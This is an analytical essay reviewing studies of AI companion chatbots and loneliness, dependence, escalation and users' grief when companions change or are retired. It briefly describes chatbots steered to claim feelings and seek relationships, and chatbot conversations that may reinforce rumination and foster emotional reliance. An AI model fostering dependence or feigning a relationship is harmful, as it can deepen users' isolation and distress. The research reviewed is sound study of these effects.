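Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked half of a large sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, puts the sample at 12,365 people. By the end, the people who talked to AI were lonelier, less satisfied with life and lower in mood than the control group, and they ate more dinners alone, though they rated the conversations as pleasant.

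A worsening relief loop might feel much like this to the user. If every chat is pleasant but the month as a whole is a bit worse, people have little reason to suspect that the chats are the cause.

The harm could be small, because a trial of this size can detect very small effects. Fréget and colleagues calculated in their pre-analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), that 8,000 people would give them an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.06 standard deviations. If answers to their 0-to-10 loneliness question had a standard deviation of 2.5, that would be a change of 0.15 points, which few people would notice in themselves.

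However, the trial may understate the effect of the conversations. According to *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), the trial's registration, people in the control group continued their usual AI use, so some of them probably confided in a chatbot too. Some people in the other group presumably skipped days. The trial therefore compared frequent personal use with less frequent use, and the effect of regular use compared with none could be larger.

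A bigger problem is that the control group had no daily task, so people may have become lonelier because of the AI or because they spent a few minutes every day on their feelings and problems. Someone who wrote about their worries in a notebook for four weeks might also end up lonelier, or at least more aware of being lonely. Fréget himself suggested to Osmonbekov that some AI conversations may "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination", leaving people less inclined to go out or call somebody.

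The participants also talked to AI because researchers asked them to, which seems to affect what people get out of it. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, had people choose whether to discuss a recent emotional experience with a human or an AI. They then randomly assigned each person to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation. Among the 944 people in the final analysis, only those who had chosen AI rated its support as better than a human's. Joan chose her companion, so she may do better with it than the average member of a French survey panel would.

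### Three smaller trials

In a two-week trial, 296 students in their first semester of university either texted a supportive chatbot called Sam, texted a randomly selected fellow student, or, as a comparison group, wrote a journal entry, according to beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The entry was one sentence a day, according to PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness*. Students who texted a peer became less lonely than they had been at the start and felt less isolated than the journal group. Those who texted Sam ended up as lonely as the journal writers.

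Negative mood, by contrast, fell immediately after texting in both the Sam group and the peer group. But Sam's effect didn't build into a lasting sense of belonging, just as the relief didn't build up in the week-long experiment by De Freitas and colleagues.

If texting a stranger reduces loneliness and texting a chatbot doesn't, someone who texts the chatbot instead loses that benefit, even if the chatbot is harmless. New students may lose more than most, since a randomly selected classmate could become a friend.

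In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, one group chatted with Replika and the other played word games, each for at least ten minutes a day. This is a better comparison than a control group that carried on as usual. Of the 183 people who started, 155 completed the 21 days. The two groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, which was measured with a questionnaire about belonging and satisfaction with one's relationships.

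The Replika group did report a stronger desire for company and support on days 7 and 14, averaging about 1.9 on a five-point scale compared with 1.5 for the word-game group. This could mean the companion left people needier between chats, but the difference had gone by day 21, when it should have been largest if need was building up. The researchers also made 18 comparisons between the groups, covering five measures at three or four surveys each, and about one of those would probably reach significance by chance.

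People's impressions of whether Replika had helped them were unreliable. Those who saw it as more humanlike said it had done more for their relationships with family and friends, but their social health scores weren't significantly better.

The remaining trial is the best known. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks. The nine groups differed in mode (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and conversation topic (personal, non-personal or open-ended). Neither mode nor topic had a significant effect on loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence or problematic use. (The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported some effects of the assigned conditions, so older accounts of the trial may mention them.)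 People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in.

Everyone in this trial used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one. If four weeks of chatting had made all 981 people equally lonelier, the nine groups would still have looked alike.

The finding about heavier use is correlational, even though it comes from a randomised trial. The researchers randomised the mode and the topic but not the amount of use beyond the daily task. People chose how long to talk, and those having a bad month may have talked for longer. The finding is therefore as open to reverse causation, where the supposed effect is really the cause, as a survey finding would be.

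Could the three smaller trials have missed a harm like the one in France? A standard approximation for the smallest difference that a trial has an 80% chance of detecting is

d = 2.8 × √(2/n)

where n is the number of people in each group and d is in standard deviations. The figures below assume groups of equal size. For the MIT and OpenAI trial, they compare one third of the participants with another third.

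| Trial | People | Length | Comparison | Result for loneliness | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French trial | 12,365 | 28 days | Usual behaviour | Higher with AI | 0.06 (as planned) |
| New students | 296 | 14 days | Human peer; one-sentence journal | Lower with a peer; no difference between chatbot and journal | 0.40 |
| Replika | 183 (155 finished) | 21 days | Word games | No significant difference | 0.45 |
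| MIT and OpenAI | 981 | 4 weeks | Other ways of using the chatbot | No significant difference between conditions | 0.22 |

Accounting for how lonely people were at the start would improve these figures somewhat, but every trial except the French one would probably still miss a rise of 0.1 standard deviations. The smaller trials therefore don't contradict a rise that small. They do suggest that a few weeks of moderate use doesn't make the average person far lonelier, but they give little support to the idea that it makes people less lonely. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported a decline in loneliness, but this is weak evidence on its own because loneliness also fell in De Freitas and colleagues' control group.

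### Surveys over a year

Surveys can follow people for longer, and they include people who chose to use chatbots. But it's hard to tell from a survey whether using a chatbot made people lonely or whether they used it because they were already lonely.

To see whether loneliness leads to chatbot use or chatbot use leads to loneliness, Folk and Dunn surveyed about 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times over a year, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes. Loneliness predicted later chatbot use, and chatbot use predicted later loneliness. A vicious circle would produce this pattern, and it is the best survey evidence that chatbot use worsens the loneliness that prompts it.

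But even when heavier use comes before greater loneliness, it may not be the cause. Suppose Joan's closest friend moves abroad in March. By April, Joan is slightly lonelier and using the app more. By August, the friend has stopped writing, and Joan is much lonelier. Her use in April predicts her loneliness in August, even after accounting for her loneliness in April, although the app didn't cause it. Folk and Dunn's study was exploratory, and ruling out this kind of explanation for its findings would require an experiment.

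For *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI once. Those who used chatbots mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing than other users, especially if they used them intensively or confided in them a lot. Intensive use in general was associated with higher wellbeing. The contrast is roughly the one between Joan and Pete. It suggests that studies that count only hours may be averaging two opposite patterns.

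However, people with smaller social networks were slightly more likely to use Character.AI mainly for companionship. Isolation could explain both this use and the low wellbeing, without either causing the other.

The same team then tried to follow 1,182 users for about a year. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), they report that people who were heavily engaged with chatbots at the start tended to remain so, and that heavier engagement at the second survey was associated with lower wellbeing. They conclude that this is mainly because heavily engaged users spent less time with other people in person.

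Their figures support a weaker conclusion. In standardised units, more intensive use went with less time in person (−0.17), and more time in person went with higher wellbeing (about 0.145, the middle of the reported range). Multiplying the two gives the part of the link that runs through human contact, about −0.025. The part that doesn't run through human contact was −0.06. Human contact therefore accounts for roughly 30% of the total:

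0.025 / (0.025 + 0.06) ≈ 0.29

The remaining −0.06 wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.074), which is presumably why the team set it aside. But that doesn't mean the effect is zero, and the estimate is larger than the part they emphasise.

The study is also weaker evidence about what came first than the word "longitudinal" suggests. The researchers measured time with other people only at the second survey, alongside the chatbot use and wellbeing it was supposed to connect. Someone who lost touch with friends that year might have used chatbots more as a result. Chatbot use at the start didn't directly predict later wellbeing once the researchers accounted for initial wellbeing and later chatbot use.

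*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a larger before-and-after study, based on Reddit posts. The researchers identified 3,451 people who wrote about "my Replika" or "my Rep" and collected their posts from the year before and the year after they first appeared in a Replika forum. They compared the changes with those in similar Reddit users who posted about other chatbots, voice assistants or neither. After joining the forum, Replika users wrote more in language that automatic classifiers linked to loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. They also expressed more grief and used more interpersonal language.

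The matching carefully accounted for earlier activity, vocabulary and signs of distress, but not for events that people hadn't written about. Someone who joins a Replika forum the week after a divorce may look just like their match until that week. Joining such a forum also gives people a place to write about loneliness, so their posts could express more of it even if they feel no lonelier. Some may also have used Replika for months before they first posted, in which case the "before" year includes some of that use.

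### What an average can hide

Most people in these trials were probably not at much risk of dependence. If regular use made 5% of people a full standard deviation lonelier and had no effect on the rest, average loneliness would rise by 0.05 standard deviations, which might be too small to detect even in the French trial. If the other 95% became 0.1 standard deviations less lonely, average loneliness would fall by 0.045 standard deviations, and the chatbot would look mildly helpful even though one user in twenty was much lonelier.

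A small average harm, as there may have been in France, could mean that nearly everyone felt very slightly worse or that a few people felt much worse. Researchers could look for the second pattern by checking whether loneliness scores became more spread out in the group that talked to AI. This check would be useful in any large trial and would need no new data.

Follow-up studies can also lose the participants whose outcomes matter most. Only 37% of the Character.AI users in *Living with AI Companions* completed the second survey. Intensive users were less likely to return, although people with lower wellbeing were more likely to. The team adjusted statistically for the differences it knew about, but these adjustments can't show what happened to the heavy users who dropped out.

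The idea of a vulnerable minority can also be misused, since researchers can invoke it to defend almost any theory that the average result doesn't support. To make it testable, they have to say beforehand who the vulnerable people are. The relief loop suggests they are people who open a companion mainly when upset and have few other sources of comfort. If regular use didn't worsen distress even among them, that would be strong evidence against this half of the escalation link.

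### Rebound or lost contact

If regular use makes some people lonelier, it could do so in two ways. One is rebound, as in the opponent-process theory, where the comfort wears off and leaves the person feeling worse than before. The other is that people see less of their friends and family. Rebound should appear within hours of a session and fade within days or weeks of stopping. Loneliness from lost contact should build up slowly and continue after the person stops, until they start seeing people again.

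There is little sign of rebound so far. Loneliness fell during the daily experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, though a little more slowly than in the control group, whereas it should have risen if each session left people worse off the next day. The students who texted Sam ended up no lonelier than the journal writers. The Replika users' extra desire for company is the closest thing to a rebound in these trials, and it didn't last. But none of these tests is conclusive, because researchers mostly measured feelings just before or after a session, or in surveys a week or more apart. They could easily miss a slump three hours after Joan closes the app.

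There is better evidence that regular use reduces social contact. In the French trial, the people who talked to AI ate more dinners alone and, according to Osmonbekov, spent less time in person with friends and family. In Zhao, Wang and colleagues' trial of AI deactivation, loneliness fell and social interaction rose.

The effect could come from people feeling less motivated to contact others. Lost time probably doesn't explain it, at least for moderate users, because a short daily chat takes too little time to replace many dinners. On the night her friend cancelled, Joan might have rung her sister if the app hadn't already calmed her down. Shi and colleagues found some support for this idea in the MIT and OpenAI trial. Over the four weeks, participants' preferences for discussing personal issues shifted towards AI and away from humans, but only when their conversations turned personal. In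 the five-minute experiments, talking to an AI also made people more willing to choose one again, including people who had originally wanted a human.

A changed preference doesn't necessarily mean less socialising, though, and Fang and colleagues found no significant difference in socialising between the groups in that same trial. Lonely or low people also tend to turn down invitations, so the solitary dinners in France could be a result of feeling worse rather than the cause. If the conversations led people to ruminate, their mood would fall first and their social lives would suffer afterwards.

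People who confide in AI don't necessarily lead isolated lives. Crédoc, a French research centre, found that 23% of people under 40 in France use AI as psychological support, a friend or a romantic partner. People who use AI in these ways had more active social lives than average but still felt lonely. Age may explain some of the difference in social activity, since younger people tend to go out more. Even so, the finding suggests that companions often supplement an unsatisfying social life rather than replace human contact entirely.

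Losing contact with people would be enough to sustain the relief loop, since Joan would have more loneliness to relieve and fewer people who could relieve it. But people can lose friends in the same way through long evenings of television or overtime.

An experiment could distinguish between the explanations by arranging a weekly meal with other people for a random half of its participants and asking half of each group to chat with an AI every day. If the chats do harm by reducing human contact, they should harm the people with weekly meals much less than the others. If the harm comes from rebound, the chats should harm both groups about equally.

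## Does use escalate as the relief wears off?

In the worked example, Joan needed longer sessions once each half-hour soothed her less. The best experiment on this question found part of that pattern. Over four weeks, a warm chatbot became less engaging and lifted people's mood less, yet they grew sadder about parting from it. But the researchers fixed session length, so nobody could talk longer to compensate. No study seems to have tracked relief and hours of use together. Most of the other evidence comes from people who feel addicted to chatbots. Many of them struggle to stop, but few describe needing more and more.

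### Four weeks with a warm or cold chatbot

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user, much as a drug trial varies the dose. They did this with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a language model's internal activity to push its replies in a chosen direction, which they applied to Llama 3.1 at five strengths from −1 to +1. Towards +1, the chatbot joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed interest in its bond with the user. Towards −1 it was formal and impersonal, and at 0 it behaved as usual. The steered personality persisted in tests, whereas users can often talk a chatbot out of a personality set only by instructions.

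The main trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the five strengths, and to either emotional topics or debates about UK policy. People then talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions roughly a month later.

The table compares the warm chatbots (+0.5 and +1) with the cold ones (−0.5 and −1).

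| Measure, in points out of 100 | Average lead of warm over cold | Change over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | 7.4 | Lead fell from 11 to 4 |
| Mood after a session, allowing for mood before it | 2.5 | Fell by 0.12 per session with warm chatbots; no clear change with cold ones |
| Feeling understood | 10.3 | Fell by 1.7 per week overall, and faster with warmer chatbots |
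| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 | Rose by 1.9 per week overall, and faster with warmer chatbots |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | 5.8 | Measured only before and after |

The warm chatbots lost some of their appeal, but less than their shrinking lead over the cold chatbots implies. Their engagement ratings fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the trial. Slightly more than half of the change in the lead came from the cold chatbots' ratings, which rose by 0.19 points per session.

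Mood is the closest measure here to relief. The fall of 0.12 points per session adds up to about 2 points out of 100, far less than the halving of relief in Joan's example. Tolerance may not have caused the fall, because people chose each day's topic from a menu of 25 and may have started with the ones that mattered most to them. They also talked on a schedule instead of when they were upset, so the trial may have measured novelty wearing off more than relief. In the week-long experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, relief from loneliness stayed roughly steady after the first day.

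### Wanting more and liking less

Kirk and colleagues treated sadness at the end of the week's conversations as a sign of wanting. This is an imperfect proxy, since people can be sad to finish a novel without craving another. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot for good, so it looks more like sadness about saying goodbye than a craving that builds with every session.

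The team also looked at behaviour. At the end of the trial, people could leave at once or stay, for no extra pay, to say goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% stayed. The odds of staying were about twice as high as after a single session, although the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to the longer or shorter study. Warm chatbots didn't get significantly more goodbyes than cold ones overall.

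The effect on intended future use is clearer. People who had talked to a warm chatbot for a month said they were more likely to seek AI companionship in future, as did those who had discussed emotional topics. A single session had no clear effect on this a month later, so repeated use seems to matter. The trial didn't follow people to see whether they acted on these intentions.

To look for individuals at risk, Kirk and colleagues calculated whether each person's liking and wanting had risen or fallen over the month.

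| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

They describe the 23% who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less as showing signals of dependency. However, this figure includes people whose ratings barely changed, and chance alone would put many people in that group. Wanting rose in 68% of participants and liking fell in 41%. If the two were unrelated, about 28% of people would show both:

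0.68 × 0.41 ≈ 0.28

The actual share was lower, because liking and wanting tended to change in the same direction. The 23% is therefore a poor estimate of how many people were becoming dependent.

Comparing the randomised groups gives better evidence, since chance should affect them all about equally. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who talked to a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more showed rising wanting and falling liking. When they compared emotional conversations with a warm chatbot to political ones with a cold chatbot, they estimated one more for every 11 people. This suggests that warmth and emotional talk lead some people to want the chatbot more while liking it less, though it doesn't show that those people were addicted.

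Kirk and colleagues say their results differ from addiction in two ways. Larger doses of a drug usually produce more dependence, but attachment and future demand peaked at a moderate level of relationship-seeking (+0.5), and the most relationship-seeking chatbot put people off. People with severe addictions also keep using despite serious harm, but after a month, there was no measurable difference in psychological health between people who used a warm chatbot and those who used a cold one. People who discussed emotional topics ended up with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. Kirk and colleagues think the more likely danger is that heavy use crowds out healthier activities.

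Even if wanting does outlast liking, relief may not be the cause, because incentive sensitisation predicts the same pattern. In Joan's worked example, shrinking relief alone made her less likely to open the app. A trial could give people free access, measure their distress before each session, and test whether those who got less relief talked for longer.

### Longer use and wider gaps

Suh and colleagues found a similar split over a longer period. Among their 114 participants, the average score for AI dependence, on a scale from 5 to 20, rose from 6.0 before the five-week experiment to 6.3 after it and 6.9 a year later. Over the follow-up year, people's motives for using AI and their positive attitudes towards it weakened. But their negative attitudes weakened too, so they may simply have been getting used to AI. Average dependence was still close to the bottom of the scale, and the study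 had no comparison group, so the rise could reflect the general spread of AI into daily life.

In *How AI Companionship Develops*, by contrast, dependence didn't grow. Over four weekly sessions with the study chatbot, companion users' average agreement with statements such as feeling an urge to use it "more and more" went from 3.7 to 3.5 out of 7, and their expected distress at losing it stayed at 2.9. About a quarter of them had dropped out by the last session. Weekly sessions may also be too far apart to show escalation, since the ducklings in Starr's experiment became more distressed only when their visits were close together.

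### How people who feel addicted describe it

Several research teams have collected Reddit posts about compulsive chatbot use and sorted them by the psychologist Mark Griffiths's six components of behavioural addiction. These are salience (the activity dominates someone's thoughts), mood modification, tolerance, withdrawal, conflict with the rest of life, and relapse.

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 posts and comments by people who described their own use as addictive. Of the 197 that mentioned symptoms, 55% described salience, 32% conflict, 23% relapse, 19% withdrawal and 14% mood modification. The symptoms they report don't include tolerance.

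Some of these accounts fit the relief loop closely. One user kept deleting and reinstalling the app, felt very stressed, and wrote that "chatting with the AI is the only thing that relieves it". (The researchers paraphrased all quotations to protect privacy.) But the largest group, with 125 cases, was absorbed in role-play, as Pete is. Another 86 were attached to a chatbot as if to a real person, and 13 couldn't stop asking it questions. Role-play can bring relief too, and 22 of the posts about it described an escape from stress or disappointment. Even so, people can clearly lose control of Pete's kind of use.

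In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2026) read 318 posts about Character.AI by users who appeared to be 13 to 17. These teenagers mentioned distress more often than creativity or boredom as their reason for starting. In 39 posts, they said they used it to cope with stress or difficulties, and in 24 they mentioned loneliness. They described it as a creative outlet in 10 posts and as a cure for boredom in 8. Conflict was the most common component of addiction, and in 60 posts teenagers expressed frustration at being unable to stop.

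Tolerance was rare here as well. In 13 posts, use had begun casually and become serious, but only five described an increase that suggests tolerance. One teenager had used the app now and then until they "started to sink into depression", when it became a daily habit. Their use escalated because their distress grew, perhaps for reasons unrelated to the app, and this can happen without each session bringing less relief.

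Few people reported tolerance, but that is only weak evidence that the relief lasts, because nobody asked them whether it had shrunk. They may not have noticed, just as Joan could sincerely praise the app while each half-hour helped her less.

*Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) draws on the largest collection, but adds less than its size suggests. The researchers used a language model to extract 8,207 descriptions of exchanges with a companion from 248,830 posts in seven Reddit communities, sort them by the companion's role, and look for signs of addiction. Mood modification was the most common sign, at 38% for romantic partners. Disruption to daily life was more often associated with AI coaches (25%) and guardians (19%), which suggests that romantic use isn't the only kind worth watching.

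However, the model defined addiction too broadly. For example, one user sent their AI boyfriend a picture of a burrito and ended up blushing and distracted at work, which the model counted as two signs of addiction. Agarwal and colleagues also renamed tolerance "attachment to chatbot", which mixes fondness with escalating use. They didn't follow users over time, so their results can't show whether anyone's use escalated.

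### What posts can and cannot show

Posts like these show that some people want to stop using a companion and find it very hard. They also suggest what brings people back, such as a bad mood or an idea for a new story.

These studies of forum posts can't show how common the problem is. Namvarpour and colleagues found their posts by searching for terms such as "addict", "craving" and "unhealthy", so the sample was bound to be full of posts about problems. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) drew on two forums devoted to the harms of AI, one of them called ChatbotAddiction, and classed 153 posts as mainly about relapse, recovery and support. Someone who enjoyed a companion for three months and then got bored has little reason to post on such forums.

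The posts also cannot establish what caused what. People who have decided they are addicted may reinterpret their past to fit that belief, and the forum gives them the vocabulary to do so. A post written after a year of heavy use is a poor record of how much relief the first conversation brought.

Interviews can include people whose use faded as well as people whose attachment grew. In *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026), one participant created a character to help with a new healthcare job and gradually came to call her a friend. Another's use "snowballed" from asking for a cookie recipe to relying on several chatbots for emotional support. But a third used a therapeutic chat every day for six months to make sense of social situations, then found they no longer needed it. So even six months of heavy use that begins as a way to deal with difficulties can be temporary.

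### When self-soothing becomes hard to control

*Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) describes a 30-year-old software developer with no psychiatric history. She was unhappy in her marriage, caring for a two-year-old who was often ill, and under pressure to return to a demanding job. She began talking to a chatbot occasionally about her relationship, and at first she felt understood and her mood improved. Over several months her use grew to several hours a day, often late at night. She talked less to her husband, they argued more, and she withdrew from other people.

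She then came to believe that her husband was secretly writing the chatbot's messages, because they said what she had longed to hear from him. She also began to suspect that she was under surveillance and that people were reading her thoughts, and she developed psychosis. Her treatment included antipsychotic medication, restored sleep, less chatbot use and psychotherapy, and her symptoms faded over the following weeks.

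The first part of this history resembles the relief loop. The chatbot soothed her, but as she used it more, her marriage and sleep got worse, which gave her more distress to soothe. Treuer and Incze suggest that her growing hours of use may reflect something like tolerance. They could equally reflect growing distress, since her marriage was deteriorating and nobody measured how much each session helped. Treuer and Incze also acknowledge that an emerging psychosis may have led her to the chatbot in the first place. The case shows that such a course is possible but not how often it happens, and psychosis is not a typical result of dependence.

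### Telling escalation from enthusiasm

Someone worried about their own or a friend's use can look for six possible signs of escalation, though each can also come from harmless enthusiasm. The comparisons below are based on the models and users' accounts, and nobody has yet tested them as a screening tool.

| Sign | More like enthusiasm | More like escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Rising time | Rises when conversations are good and falls when they get dull | Rises although each session helps less |
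| Night use | Late nights when the next day is free | Staying up later than intended, then feeling worse the next day |
| First resort in distress | Tries something else if the companion doesn't help | Keeps returning even when it doesn't help |
| Failed attempts to stop | Seldom wants to stop, or stops easily when busy | Wants to stop but returns when upset |
| Abandoned ways of coping | Old methods still work when needed | Old methods no longer help, or feel impossible to try |
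| Lost human contact | Skips the odd plan but still sees people | Keeps turning people down and is lonelier for it |

Rising time is the easiest sign to measure but one of the least informative. One teenager in the study by Namvarpour and colleagues reported 89 hours of screen time in a week, which is alarming at any age, but smaller increases are hard to interpret without knowing why they happened. The three core features of gaming disorder in ICD-11 are impaired control, giving gaming priority over other interests and daily activities, and continuing despite negative consequences, typically over 12 months. None of them includes hours of play. These features are a sensible guide to whether companion use has become harmful, though they don't show whether relief is the reason.

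There is less evidence on night use, mainly the clinical case and teenagers' complaints about lost sleep. It deserves attention because tiredness can worsen the next day's mood, and so late use can strengthen the low mood that prompts it. But insomnia and loneliness also peak at night for people who have never used a companion. It helps to ask whether the app kept the person awake or they opened it because they were already awake.

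Nguyen and colleagues count relying primarily on AI to manage emotions as a possible sign of overreliance. Many of the teenagers used Character.AI to cope, and one called it their main way to cope. It is normal to turn to one thing first, but Joan's habit would be more worrying if she no longer tried anything else when the app failed to calm her.

Failed attempts to stop are probably the strongest sign, because enthusiasts rarely try. In the posts collected by Shen and colleagues, 28 people rated their attempts to break the habit, often by deleting the app or their account. Thirteen found them helpful and 15 did not. Fifteen of the teenagers' posts also described a relapse, and some teenagers reinstalled the app whenever they felt low, as the relief loop predicts. This sign can mislead when someone tries to stop only out of embarrassment. One teenager asked whether heavy use was bad if it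 brought them joy, and someone like that may go back because they never wanted to give it up.

In 16 of the teenagers' posts, teenagers had dropped hobbies such as drawing and writing, and one wanted to regain the ability to handle emotions without the bots. No study seems to have tracked how people's other ways of coping changed as their companion use grew. Any absorbing new interest displaces older ones, so the useful test is whether the older ways of coping still work. If a run after a bad day still makes Joan feel better, she has kept an alternative even if she rarely uses it.

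Lost human contact has the strongest support, since it appears in the French trial as well as in the clinical case and 24 of the teenagers' posts. But people may lose contact before their use becomes heavy, and they can also regain it. In 18 posts, teenagers said they used Character.AI less once they had made friends, started a relationship or become busy with other things, often without deciding to stop. Their heavy use seems to have depended on what was missing from the rest of their lives.

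## What happens when people lose or give up their companion?

Some people become very distressed when a company changes or removes their AI companion, and their reactions mostly look like grief for that particular companion. But when ordinary ChatGPT users gave up AI for two weeks, their mood didn't measurably change. Neither finding rules out withdrawal in heavy users, because nobody seems to have tested whether a different companion would relieve their distress.

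### Withdrawal, grief and annoyance

Suppose Joan's companion app closes overnight. If she is in withdrawal, she misses the relief the conversations gave her, and any equally soothing companion should help. If she is grieving, she misses the character she has talked to all year, and another with the same manner would not replace it. Or she may be annoyed because she paid for twelve months and the app closed after four.

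When someone loses or gives up an AI companion, the most useful thing to observe is how much an equivalent replacement relieves their distress. A smoker whose brand disappears from the shops buys another brand and feels better within minutes, but someone whose dog has died doesn't feel much better when a neighbour lends them a different dog.

| | Withdrawal | Grief | Annoyance |
|---|---|---|---|
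| What the person misses | Relief | One particular companion | A service, or a say in what happens to it |
| Effect of a new, equally soothing companion | Removes most of the distress | Helps little | Helps if it works as well |
| Effect of a refund and an apology | None | None | Helps |
| Effect of getting the old companion back | Helps | Helps | Helps |

The last row shows why it isn't enough to find that people feel better once a company reverses a change. Even the replacement test has two weaknesses. A new companion doesn't know Joan's history, so it may fail to soothe her because it is a weaker dose. If it does soothe her, it may be relieving loneliness she had before she installed the app. Evidence of withdrawal would also have to show that she felt worse without her companion than she did before installing the app.

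### Replika in 2023

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that children could access sexual content. The company removed erotic role-play for users everywhere. Companions that used to flirt now replied "let's change the subject", though users could still talk to them about other things.

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 3,072 posts in Replika forums from the weeks before the change with 9,721 from the weeks after it. Negative posts rose from about 23 to 141 a day, and positive posts from 24 to 60. The share of posts that were negative rose by 11 percentage points. That share fell by 1 point over the same dates in 2022 and by 4 points around a different Replika update in June 2023, so neither the time of year nor a general dislike of updates explains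 the rise.

Posts containing phrases linked to poor mental health, such as "I feel alone", rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% of posts to 0.65%. That is a fivefold increase, but from a tiny base. The researchers also read 100 of the posts that their software had classed as sad, and in 40 of them people linked their sadness to losing their Replika. The forums evidently contained annoyance as well as grief, since 321 posts after the change mentioned refunds.

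Withdrawal is a less natural explanation, because users could still talk to their companions. Someone who used Replika to calm down after work could still do so, unless the erotic role-play was what calmed them or the companion's new coldness made the conversations less calming. In late March, the company let existing users go back to the old version, but the posts in the study end in February, so they can't show how quickly those users' distress lifted.

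In a separate survey, 120 Replika users imagined losing several things for good. On a 100-point scale, they expected to mourn their Replika (64) less than a pet (75) but more than a favourite brand (47) or any other technology on the list, including a favourite app and a voice assistant. They expected to be about as disappointed at losing the app as at losing Replika (75 for both). If they had valued Replika only as a good service, they should also have expected to mourn it about as much as the app. But the team recruited them through Replika's official forums, with help from its chief executive, so they were probably unusually devoted. They were also only predicting how they would feel.

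The best evidence that these reactions aren't just withdrawal comes from an experiment in which 302 companion users imagined an update. Mourning averaged 14 out of 100 when the companion stayed the same and 21 when it got better at understanding language. It averaged 40 when the companion could talk to thousands of people at once and was in love with more than 600 of them. This companion would still be available at any hour and might be just as comforting. People seem to have minded how it had changed, a reaction closer to grief or jealousy than to withdrawal.

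### GPT-4o and its replacement

OpenAI removed GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model known for its warmth, when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. After protests, it brought the model back within days, then retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. GPT-4o's removal comes close to a natural test of whether another chatbot can replace a lost one, since users immediately had another in the same app.

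Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts by 381 accounts that used the hashtag #Keep4o over nine days in August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical purposes. Many people also objected to having no choice. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote. Lai argues that this loss of choice turned private grievances into a collective protest. If so, some of the anger was about how OpenAI treated its customers and shouldn't be counted as withdrawal.

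Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from the #keep4o protest, covering August 2025 to March 2026, and used a language model to sort them. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent alternative. Only 2.3% of all interpretable posts were mainly about alternatives. These figures don't show that users found no acceptable replacement, because people who had happily moved to another chatbot had little reason to keep posting under that hashtag.

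GPT-5 may also have been a poor substitute. As Wu notes, OpenAI presented a reduction in unhealthy emotional reliance as one of GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o, and some users complained that the new model ignored their feelings. Someone who found no comfort in GPT-5 could have been missing the relief GPT-4o had provided or grieving the loss of a particular companion, and the posts don't show which.

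*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that Replika's change produced stronger signs of loss than the launch of GPT-5 did. In both cases, people who described the chatbot as a partner they were attached to were more likely to express poor mental health. This is consistent with grief, but these people may also have relied on the chatbot most for relief.

### Outages and bans

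Outages could provide a cleaner test of withdrawal, because the companion returns unchanged after a few hours and users have little to grieve. Withdrawal should build while the site is down and disappear soon after it comes back. Nobody seems to have measured users' moods during an outage, so the evidence is anecdotal.

Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, drew on 3,930 Reddit posts that seemed relevant to teenagers. One user woke up, found the site unavailable and had a panic attack. Another built a version of the platform with an AI coding tool because they couldn't bear to wait for the site to return. This account most resembles withdrawal because the user was willing to accept a substitute, though it's unclear whether the substitute helped. A third user, by contrast, expected that a character recreated on another service wouldn't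 feel like the same companion. The researchers inferred ages from the text and paraphrased the quotations, so these accounts show that such reactions occur but not how common they are among teenagers.

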